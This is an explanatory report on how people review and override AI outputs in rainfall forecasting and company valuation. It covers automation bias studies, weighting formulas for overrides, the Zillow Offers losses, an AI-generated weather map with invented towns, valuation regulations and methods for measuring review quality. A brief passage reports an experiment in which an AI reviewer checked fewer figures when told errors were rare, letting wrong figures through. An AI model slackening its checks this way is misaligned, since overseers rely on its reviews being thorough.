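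The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly harsh, because nobody knows beforehand which one will do better. Picking the winner afterwards also credits it with any luck it had. These two effects might explain a small loss, but hardly the large difference between the two kinds of task.

Later work has disputed how far the finding still applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which might have meant the problem was fading. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the original team, suggests it was not. The team used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 had included 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and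 AI alone (g = −0.35).

The new analysis covers only generative AI, so it is more relevant to reviewing a language model's workbook than to correcting a rainfall forecast. The second figure comes from only 171 of its 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this. In a valuation, the agent might do the arithmetic while the reviewer handles the questions about customers and contracts.

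### Distrust after a visible mistake

Reviewers may also overrule a model because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones, with money at stake. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also watched it beat a person, and they forgave human mistakes more readily.

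A forecaster who remembers a model's public failure, such as the false rain of 2025, may delete real drizzle from a later version that no longer has the fault. Many people distrust AI forecasts without having studied any errors. In a Met Office survey, 11% of the public were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts and 30% in traditional ones, according to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026).

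In a follow-up published in 2018, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. Just under half chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could. About as many people chose the model when they were allowed changes of up to 2 points on a 100-point scale as when they were allowed up to 10. So a firm that limits the size of overrides need not expect its staff to abandon the model.

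Reviewers sometimes make the opposite mistake and accept a machine's output too readily, so a low number of overrides does not prove that the model is right.

### Zillow Offers

The best-known failure of automated pricing involved homes rather than companies. Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, repaired and resold houses. An algorithm helped predict what each house would sell for some months later. Because the houses soon went back on the market, Zillow found out how wrong its prices were.

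Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032, according to its letter to shareholders of 2 November. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and it forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million for the fourth quarter. It closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

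The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the business, reported later that month that Zillow had been trying to buy homes faster and had limited its pricing experts' power to change the algorithm's prices. Zillow's public explanation was that forecasting was difficult. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that the experts would have set better prices. They might have lowered the offers, or raised them to win more sales, as the managers in the sales study often did.

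Changing prices one house at a time was also a poor defence against this kind of error. When a whole market turns, every price can look reasonable compared with recent sales and still be a few per cent too high. Suppose the model's errors on single homes have a spread of 10% and are unrelated to one another. It is then ordinary for one house to sell for 4% less than predicted, but the average error of 100 homes should have a spread of only 10%/√100, or 1%, so an average shortfall of 4% is strong evidence that something has changed. The right response is to stop buying or lower every offer, and the person who sees the average needs the authority to do so.

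### How much weight the reviewer's estimate deserves

A reviewer doesn't have to choose between the model's estimate and their own, because a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. Let M be the model's forecast, F the forecaster's and w the forecaster's weight:

combined forecast = w × F + (1 − w) × M

If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the weight that gives the smallest squared error is

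w = (m² − c × m × f)/(m² + f² − 2 × c × m × f)

Here m and f are the spreads (standard deviations) of the model's and the forecaster's past errors, and c is the correlation between those errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

Suppose the model's errors have a spread of 10 mm and the forecaster's 15 mm. If the errors are unrelated, the forecaster's weight, w, is 100/(100 + 225), or 31%. The forecaster is less accurate than the model but still deserves almost a third of the weight, because some of the errors cancel. The combined forecast's errors have a spread of 8.3 mm, smaller than the model's alone. When the model forecasts 20 mm and the forecaster 40 mm, the best combination is about 26 mm.

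| Correlation between errors | Forecaster's best weight | Spread with that weight, mm | Spread with a simple average, mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.5 |

At a correlation of 0.67, the forecaster's weight falls to zero. The forecaster's error is then the model's error plus an unrelated error, so including the forecaster's estimate doesn't improve the result. Replacing the model's forecast entirely with the forecaster's gives a spread of 15 mm in every row, the worst result in the table.

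Human and model errors can easily become highly correlated. A forecaster who starts from the model's forecast and adjusts it will share most of its errors, and so will an analyst who relies on the same optimistic company accounts as the agent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studied a range of real forecasting tasks and concluded that this correlation largely determines whether combining people and models helps. It also concluded that the conditions for a benefit can be strict and that current models don't naturally meet them. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

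The same formula explains the broken-leg case. The model's 10 mm spread describes ordinary days. If the forecaster has good evidence that a faulty satellite reading has put the storm in the wrong place, the model's likely error today might be 40 mm, while the forecaster's is still 15 mm. If the two errors are unrelated, the forecaster's weight rises to 1,600/(1,600 + 225), or 88%, and the combined forecast rises to nearly 38 mm.

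Averaging two forecasts can hide a dangerous possibility, just as smoothing does. If the warning level is 30 mm, a combined forecast of 26 mm would not reach it, even though the forecaster considers 40 mm likely. For warnings, the forecaster should instead combine the probabilities of exceeding 30 mm. In a valuation, a firm can measure these spreads for next year's sales but not for the discount rate, so any weight used there is a judgment.

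### A rule for overrides

A reviewer should change an output only for a specific reason that a colleague could check. The reason should be a fact the model lacked or a known fault in the model, and it should show which way the output is wrong. For example, gauges upwind may have already collected three times the forecast amount, or a company's largest customer may have given notice. An impression that the output looks a bit low is not enough. Without such a reason, the reviewer should leave the output unchanged, which rules out most of the small changes that did harm in the sales study. If the same reason would apply to every similar forecast, the correction should be made in the software.

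Where possible, the reviewer should base the size of the change on the fact that prompted it. If a company with sales of $100 million is losing a customer who buys $8 million, the reviewer should take $8 million out of the sales forecast, remove the costs that will disappear with it, and leave the other assumptions alone. When the fact shows the direction of the change but not its size, the reviewer should move the model's figure only part of the way towards their own estimate, using a weight based on past errors. A firm with no record of those errors yet could set the limit at half the distance, which is the right weight for a reviewer exactly as accurate as the model. Anyone who wants to go further should have to show that they are more accurate than the model or that they know a decisive fact it doesn't account for.

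In business, a second person should confirm any change that raises a value, because the managers often erred by being too optimistic. Heavy-rain warnings should not require this step, because the models tend to predict too little rain and a delay can lead to deaths.

A reviewer can sometimes show that an output is unreliable without knowing the right answer. For example, the workbook may not balance for reasons nobody has found, or the model may not have been tested on an input that has changed. The reviewer should then withhold the output, because adjusting it would only make it look checked. A weather service still has to publish a forecast, but it can fall back on a physics-based model or an ensemble that doesn't share the fault. A valuer can delay the report, or give a range from another method and state what is missing. If the same doubt affects many outputs at once, as it did at Zillow,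 the firm should stop using the model for new decisions until it finds the cause.

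## Assigning the review and the responsibility

Reviewers can overrule only the outputs they see. A rainfall forecast has too many values for anyone to read them all, and a large lender may value hundreds of companies a month, so most outputs get only a software check before release. Someone has to choose which outputs a person will examine, and someone has to be responsible for the others.

### Choosing the outputs a person will see

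It makes sense to first review the outputs that could do the most damage. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies this idea to whole models, advising banks to oversee most closely those that affect large portfolios or serve an important purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement.

The stakes of a single output should be judged from the situation it concerns, because the output itself may be wrong. Forecasters who look only at towns where the model predicts more than 30 mm will miss a town where it predicts 8 mm and 45 mm falls. They would do better to pick places where heavy rain would do the most harm, such as a steep valley with a campsite. A lender can choose which valuations to review by the size of the loan, because a model that undervalues a company also makes it look less important. Both methods still miss small cases, whose errors can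 add up. If a model overvalues 400 companies worth $2 million each by 10%, the total error is $80 million, although no single valuation is large enough to be reviewed.

Software can also flag cases where two models disagree. If AIFS forecasts 10 mm and the IFS 45 mm, at least one of them is off by 17.5 mm or more. But the two models share a starting analysis, so they can also share its errors. Two valuations can also agree by accident, when one combines too high a growth rate with too high a discount rate. Comparing the assumptions as well as the values would expose this. The analysts Lu and colleagues compared agreed within 10% on only 24% of share prices, so a 10% threshold for flagging disagreements would send about three in four cases to a reviewer, even if both valuations came from professionals.

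A test for unfamiliar inputs can catch cases in which both models fail together. The simplest version flags any input outside the range of the training data, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the correlation between companies' sales and their staff numbers is 0.8. A company with sales 1.5 standard deviations above average and staff 1.5 below is odd, although neither figure is extreme. A measure called the squared Mahalanobis distance detects it:

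D² = (a² − 2 × c × a × b + b²)/(1 − c²)

Here a and b are the two figures, in standard deviations from their averages, and c is the correlation. For the odd company, D² is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36, or 22.5. For a company 1.5 standard deviations above average on both figures, it is only 2.5. Even D² covers only the model's inputs, so it can't show that buyers now pay less for the same earnings.

Reviewing a random sample of the remaining outputs shows what the other rules miss. Suppose a firm produces 500 valuations a month and its rules flag 30 of them for review. The reviewer also checks 10 of the other 470 at random. If 6 of the year's 120 random reviews find a serious error, about 5% of the unflagged valuations probably have one. More than 20 valuations with serious errors would then go out unreviewed each month, and the firm should look for what the six had in common.

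Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random ones include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs have errors, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. If only one output in 1,000 has an error, the chance for a sample of 50 falls to 5%. Finding errors also depends on whether reviewers check individual points or whole maps. If 100 of the 500,000 points on the AIFS grid have false rain, 500 random points will include at least one of them about 10% of the time, whereas a single map of ten-day rainfall could show them all.

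### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Reviewers who are sent the right outputs to check may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This worried forecasters long before AI. In 1977 Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service used the term "meteorological cancer" for the habit of passing on computer guidance without analysing the weather.

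Few experiments have tested forecasters or business valuers reviewing AI output, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted the aid and the researchers had told the students that the gauges were always correct. A forecaster who doesn't check the radar because the model shows a dry day makes the first mistake, and one who drops a well-founded doubt because the model shows 20 mm makes the second.

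Experience reduces reviewers' tendency to accept AI errors but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

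Valuers are susceptible to a related effect, anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number the person has already seen. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) let estate agents inspect a house and gave them information packs with different asking prices. Agents who saw a higher asking price generally valued the house more highly, yet few listed that price among their main considerations. An AI-built workbook could anchor valuers in the same way, because it supplies a starting number for every assumption.

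Balisagar describes an experiment with 758 management consultants that comes closer to business analysis. On tasks that a language model could do well, consultants who used it worked faster and better. On a task just beyond its ability, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The consultants were producing answers rather than reviewing finished work, and the model dates from 2023. Current models can do far more, but that doesn't make it easier to tell which tasks are beyond them.

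Better models can make reviewing harder by making errors rarer, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

### What has reduced automation bias

Fairly direct evidence supports making an estimate before seeing the model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose food substitutions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions of the task made people think first, for instance by having them decide before the AI's answer appeared. As a group, these versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than versions that only explained the AI's answer, but they were also the least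 popular.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports less encouraging results from a test of veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The method seems to make people more independent, which helps only if their own judgment is good. It did not lengthen the task, though, and it gives a firm a record of what its reviewers would have said without the model.

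Adding a second reviewer may not catch more errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss an event that their automated aid had not reported, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members saw the same aid, so a second reviewer may help more if they work from the radar or the accounts without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. This independent review costs much more, so it makes sense mainly for large deals.

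Showing uncertainty improved decisions in a weather task. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had people decide whether to pay for salting roads on cold nights. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. Combining the probability with advice on what to do worked best. But in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that an AI's confidence score helped people judge when to trust it without making their final decisions more accurate.

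Reviewers can test rainfall probabilities against gauge readings, but they have no comparable measurements for testing a valuation agent's stated confidence in a discount rate. A range that looks precise could also make a reviewer less careful.

Requiring written reasons has reduced the opposite mistake, changing a forecast without cause. In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), Paul Goodwin found that people who had to give a reason for each adjustment to a sales forecast made fewer unnecessary adjustments and still made the useful ones. But if only changes need a reason, accepting the model's answer becomes the easy choice. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) suggests a way to avoid this, since it found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the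 accuracy of their decisions. For an important output, a reviewer should therefore write down their reasons whether they accept or change it.

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't give an exact ranking. For rainfall, the best-supported step is to show the forecaster the ensemble's probabilities. For valuation, it makes more sense for reviewers to set their own ranges first and record the reasons for the final figure.

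### The map with invented towns

The National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on Saturday 3 January 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*). The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed calmer weather for "Whata Bod". Neither town exists, and Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the map had several other spelling and geographical errors.

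The agency confirmed that a local office had used AI to create the base map, the layer beneath the forecast that shows places. The errors on the map are therefore not evidence that the wind forecast was wrong or that AI weather models are unreliable. In its statement, the agency did not say who had approved the map or whether anyone other than its maker had checked it.

Choosing which outputs to review by their stakes would probably have missed this error. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, told Mellen that the forecast was fairly mild and that he doubted the service would use generative AI for a dangerous event. Comparing models wouldn't have helped either, because the error was in the map's labels, not the wind forecast. A hard check would have caught it, because software can compare every label with the US government's database of place names. Anyone who knew the area would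 also have caught it by reading the map. The office could have avoided the problem by using an ordinary digital map, where AI doesn't generate the labels.

The false map stayed online until Monday, when the Washington Post contacted officials. The agency said it had quickly corrected the map and posted updates. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* reports that the replacement also seemed to be AI-generated, with fewer errors.

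In its statement, the agency did not announce a new approval step. It said that AI was uncommon in public material but not prohibited, and that it would keep evaluating the results and stop using AI where it did not work. This was probably not the first such error. On 25 November, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, although the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

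John Sokich, who retired in January 2025 after 45 years at the National Weather Service, told Mellen that the service tests products rigorously before they become operational and has a policy of labelling experimental ones. He thought the missing label was an oversight. Social media posts may get less scrutiny than formal products. The service's policy directive *Social Media* (2023) does not treat social media as a primary channel for official forecasts and warnings, though it acknowledges that the public looks there. The service had also lost hundreds of staff in the previous year, but nobody has shown that this caused the mistake.

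NASA has a stricter written rule that requires employees to label AI-generated media and have a subject expert review its scientific accuracy. An expert who checked the wind but not the towns might still have missed Whata Bod, so someone has to be responsible for the whole map.

### Who answers for a weather warning

National weather services usually have the authority to issue official warnings. US law puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of storm warnings, and forecasters in the National Weather Service's offices issue them. German law gives the same task to DWD. ECMWF supplies forecasts to national services and leaves public warnings to them. A private company can run AIFS and publish the forecast, but that forecast isn't an official warning. Local or state officials usually decide whether to evacuate.

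Having this authority doesn't always mean paying for mistakes. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of fishermen who drowned in a storm off New England sued the government because it had not repaired a faulty weather buoy. They won at trial, but the appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the law protected the government's choices about how to run its forecasting. A US forecaster's errors are therefore more likely to lead to an internal review or public criticism than to damages.

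### Who answers for a valuation

A valuer bears more personal responsibility. The main global rules come from the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) and cover both companies and property. Valuers must follow them when a law, a professional body or a contract requires it. The edition of IVSC's *International Valuation Standards* effective from 31 January 2025 has a chapter on valuation models. IVSC's *New edition of the International Valuation Standards (IVS) published* explains that a valuation produced with a model needs professional judgment to comply with the standards.

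IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft Red Line* (2026), a draft of the next edition, makes the valuer responsible for compliance even when an AI tool's reasoning can't readily be explained or verified. It requires quality controls on such tools and a record of any significant use of AI. Even an accurate model can't produce a compliant valuation without a valuer's judgment.

The draft requires valuers to understand how their model operates, but it also allows for tools whose outputs nobody can readily explain. A valuer can understand how a neural network was trained and tested without knowing why it gave one company a multiple of eight. The draft doesn't settle whether that is enough, which would depend on the valuer's judgment and on how well they documented the model's limits.

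*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out more specific rules from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). The rules took effect on 9 March 2026 and apply to RICS members and regulated firms when AI has a material effect on a surveying service. Surveying mostly concerns land, buildings and construction, so the rules don't cover many business valuers.

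Under these rules, a named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written record of whether an AI output is reliable enough to use, and accept responsibility for using it. The record must include the assumptions, each concern and what could reduce it. If the output isn't fit for its purpose, the firm must tell the client. Firms that produce outputs in high volume don't need a record for each one, but they must check random samples regularly and remain accountable for every output. Firms must also tell clients in writing, before using AI, what they will use it for.

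The US rule on automated valuations is narrower. It took effect on 1 October 2025 and requires random sample testing and controls against data manipulation and conflicts of interest, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) says the rule covers models that mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities use to value a consumer's main home. Bunting and Brown's *Final AVM Rule Affects Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Issuers* adds that it also covers business loans secured on such a home. If a baker borrows against her house to expand her bakery, the rule applies to an automated valuation of the house but not of the bakery.

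Bank guidance on models applies to business valuation, but it leaves a large gap. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

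The guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It therefore covers a statistical model that predicts a company's value, but not a language-model agent that builds a discounted cash flow valuation. Banks still have to decide for themselves which controls are suitable for the agent. Another regulator's notice, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

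| Rules | In force | Company valuations | Property valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVSC, current edition | 31 January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| IVSC, draft | Proposed for 31 January 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| RICS standard on AI | 9 March 2026 | Only as part of a surveying service | Yes |
| US rule on automated home valuations | 1 October 2025 | No | Main homes that secure a loan |
| US bank guidance, not binding | 17 April 2026 | Statistical models, mainly at large banks | Statistical models, mainly at large banks |

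Courts have started to hold expert witnesses to a similar duty. Balisagar describes *Matter of Weber*, in which a damages expert had used an AI tool to cross-check his calculations. He couldn't explain what he had asked it, which sources it had used or how it had reached its figures, and the New York court found his testimony unreliable. In *Kohls v Ellison*, a federal court in Minnesota excluded an academic's declaration because it cited nonexistent articles generated by a language model.

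Balisagar concludes that whoever signs a report must verify it and can't pass that duty to the machine. He also rejects comparing the machine's output to a junior colleague's work, because an expert can question a colleague about their reasons. That argument is weaker for an agent's workbook, whose formulas and sources a reviewer can trace, than for a bare number from a chatbot. In both cases the signer needs to keep a record of the inputs, the model version and their own checks, or they may end up like the expert in *Weber*.

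### Surveys of errors that reached clients

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many AI errors in finance get past review, but neither measured how many. Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, surveyed its users and published the results on 10 September. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.

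The headline overstates the survey's findings. The 62% is a share of people, not firms, and some of them may have been thinking of an error that reached only their own managers. Of that group, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they suspected an error but had not seen one. Macabacus, which sells tools for checking documents, also has an interest in the result. Its figures on attitudes are more useful. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their models and presentations, but only 29% of the senior staff who review that work.

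The other survey comes from Workiva, which sells software for corporate reporting. It had more than 2,200 respondents, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026). FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI-generated content in annual reports without human review. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board.

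That second figure is better evidence than a suspicion because it refers to errors that auditors found. But news outlets disagree about what it means. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, says the same 26% of executives reported errors that were caught before they reached outsiders or the board, which would mean that review worked. On either reading, 26% is a share of executives, not of documents, so a company with a single error in 10,000 pages counts the same as one with an error on every page.

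## Measuring whether the review works

The surveys of finance staff counted people who had noticed or suspected an AI error, so they can't show how often reviewers miss one. To measure that, a weather service or valuation firm needs its own records. A weather service can compare those records with rain gauge readings, but a valuation firm needs a substitute for the true value.

### What to record

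Each entry in the review log should include the model's raw output, the reviewer's final version, the reason for any change and, once known, the outcome. If the edited figure overwrites the raw one, nobody can later tell whether the edit helped. The log should also include outputs the reviewer accepted unchanged, because accepting a bad forecast is also a mistake.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology keeps much of this information in a system called Jive, which Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*. Jive stores automated forecasts, the official forecasts that forecasters may have edited, and measurements from weather stations. Its scores showed that forecasters were improving the wind forecasts for high mountain peaks. Staff then interviewed the forecasters to learn how they did it,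 and automated the method. If the forecasters had written down their reasons for each edit, staff would have had some of that information from the start.

The two versions also have to predict the same thing. Jive showed that the Bureau's automated wind forecasts predicted the wind on the hour, while forecasters predicted the peak during the hour. The Bureau now issues a separate forecast for each. A valuation firm would have the same problem if its model valued a whole business and its reviewer valued a minority stake.

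Recording an accepted output should take as much effort as recording a changed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work.

### Scoring the same cases before and after review

The basic test is to score the raw and final versions of each output against the outcome and compare the averages. Both averages must cover the same cases, so Jive drops a case from both if either forecast is missing.

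This comparison can reveal harm that forecasters don't notice. In the 2016 dry season, forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory edited the automated temperature forecasts and made them less accurate, but had no scores showing this. Once they saw the results, they mostly left the automated forecasts alone, and in later seasons short-range forecasts gained more than a day of lead time at the same accuracy.

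Edits in Western Australia had the opposite effect. Automated wind forecasts for the state's southwest were too low because the calibration data included stations that measured wind at non-standard heights. Forecasters who knew about the bias corrected it, and in winter 2023 they gained one to two days at short lead times.

Scoring only the changed outputs can make a reviewer who does very little look best. Suppose two forecasters each review 1,000 rainfall forecasts. One changes five and reduces the error by 20 mm each time, while the other changes 50 and reduces it by 8 mm each time. The first has the better average per change but removes only 100 mm of error in total, compared with 400 mm for the second. Scoring only the changes also leaves out every bad forecast the reviewer accepted.

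Scoring only the memorable days is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model forecasts 20 mm on each of 100 days, and 20 mm falls on 90 of them and 40 mm on the other ten. A forecaster who raises every forecast to 40 mm is exactly right on the ten days that people remember, but the average error over all 100 days rises from 2 to 18 mm. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) calls the resulting choice between an honest forecast and a high score the "forecaster's dilemma".

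### Scoring rare heavy rain

Averaging over all days avoids that dilemma but can hide real skill in extreme weather. During Australia's "Black Summer" of 2019–2020, the official and automated forecasts of maximum temperature had similar ordinary squared errors. The forecasters believed they were doing better on extreme heat, and a score that counted only errors affecting very high temperatures confirmed it. By that score, the official forecasts had an advantage of about a day at short lead times.

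Loveday and Hertneky used a similar score for rain, a weighted version of the CRPS:

weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² w(z) dz

F(z) is again the forecast probability of z mm or less, and H(z) is 0 below the observed amount and 1 otherwise. The weight w(z) can be 1 above a warning level and 0 below it. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for a warning level of 30 mm when the model forecasts 20 mm and the forecaster raises the forecast to 45 mm.

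| Rain that fell | Model's score, forecast of 20 mm | Forecaster's score, forecast of 45 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 10 | 5 |
| 5 mm | 0 | 15 |

Raising the forecast improves the score by 5 if the storm comes and worsens it by 15 if it doesn't, so it improves the score on average only when the storm is more than 75% likely. The score covers every day, so a forecaster can't improve it by always predicting a storm.

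The location of the rain also affects the score. If a forecaster sharpens a blurred storm but puts it in the next valley, a comparison at single points penalizes the forecast in both valleys. Loveday and Hertneky reduced this effect by treating all the forecast values around a gauge as an ensemble. They used 973 daily runs from January 2022 to August 2024 to compare GraphCast with a US physics-based model that has a 3 km grid. Over areas of similar size, the physics-based model was better at extreme rain only at short lead times. The ranking changed with the size of the area, so a weather service should choose the size before it sees the scores.

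Even 32 months is a short time to test forecasts of rare events. The study's higher threshold was an amount of rain that a station should exceed in one of every 1,000 six-hour periods, or about four times in 973 days. Pooling many stations helps, but 20 gauges under one storm don't provide 20 independent tests. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which tested a system for forecasting heavy rain, found that a year of forecasts gave limited evidence even for 5 mm in an hour, and less for heavier rain.

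Suppose reviewers correct a wrong forecast on three heavy-rain days in a year and never make a right one wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, all three would help one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that review works. With six corrections and no harmful changes, the chance falls to one in 64. A service with few storms may need to combine several years of data, provided the model and the review method haven't changed much.

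### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Average error shows how much review improves the outputs. To see how well reviewers detect faults, a firm first has to define a fault, such as a rainfall error above 20 mm or a balance sheet that doesn't balance. It can then calculate two rates:

catch rate = faulty outputs flagged/all faulty outputs

false-alarm rate = sound outputs flagged/all sound outputs

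Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer flags 14 faulty outputs and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 14 of the 63 flags, or 22%, are correct, and the reviewer misses six faulty outputs.

The table shows what happens if a better model makes one-tenth as many faults. The last column assumes the reviewer also becomes less willing to flag outputs, catching 50% of faults and flagging 1% of sound outputs.

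| Average per 1,000 outputs | 20 faults | 2 faults, same reviewer | 2 faults, less willing reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 14 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 49 | 49.9 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 22% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Faults missed | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |

If each flag takes an hour to investigate, finding one fault takes 4.5 hours in the first case and about 37 in the second. The reviewer who flags less readily has a higher share of correct flags but misses half the faults. A manager who looked only at that share would prefer this reviewer.

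Such a shift is realistic. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rare, people raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets.

Merely believing that errors are rare may have a similar effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but a firm should have good evidence before it tells reviewers that a new model makes a tenth as many errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of outputs are faulty, the firm would need to check about 1,500 at random and find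 no faults.

### Tests with planted errors

Records of real reviews include only the errors that someone eventually found. Rain gauges reveal most bad rainfall forecasts, but a missed error in a valuation may never be discovered, so a valuation firm can't calculate what share of errors its reviewers catch. If the firm plants errors in some workbooks, it knows how many there are and can count how many the reviewers miss.

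Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran such a test in *EduPanel*, using teaching videos instead of forecasts or valuations. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos themselves, then judged an AI's scores and explanations. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. At those overall rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 outputs above would catch about nine of the 20 faults and raise 98 false alarms. Real work could be harder, because the researchers altered more than a quarter of the scores and real faults are usually rarer. The test measured whether experts noticed an error, not whether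 they would have corrected it before release.

Planted errors may differ from natural ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports that spreadsheet-checking software found 50 to 80% of planted errors in earlier tests. In the paper's own study, such software found almost none of the natural errors, 84% of which came from faulty planning. The difference seems small for people. They found 56% of the natural errors, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people find 50 to 60% of planted ones.

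A good test should include errors of judgment and missing information as well as broken formulas. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. In a valuation, the equivalent would be a debt left out of the accounts. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging almost everything.

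Reviewers who recognise a test can also distort the result. Many airports test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of these images. But in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate a sample and found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the images because they looked fake.

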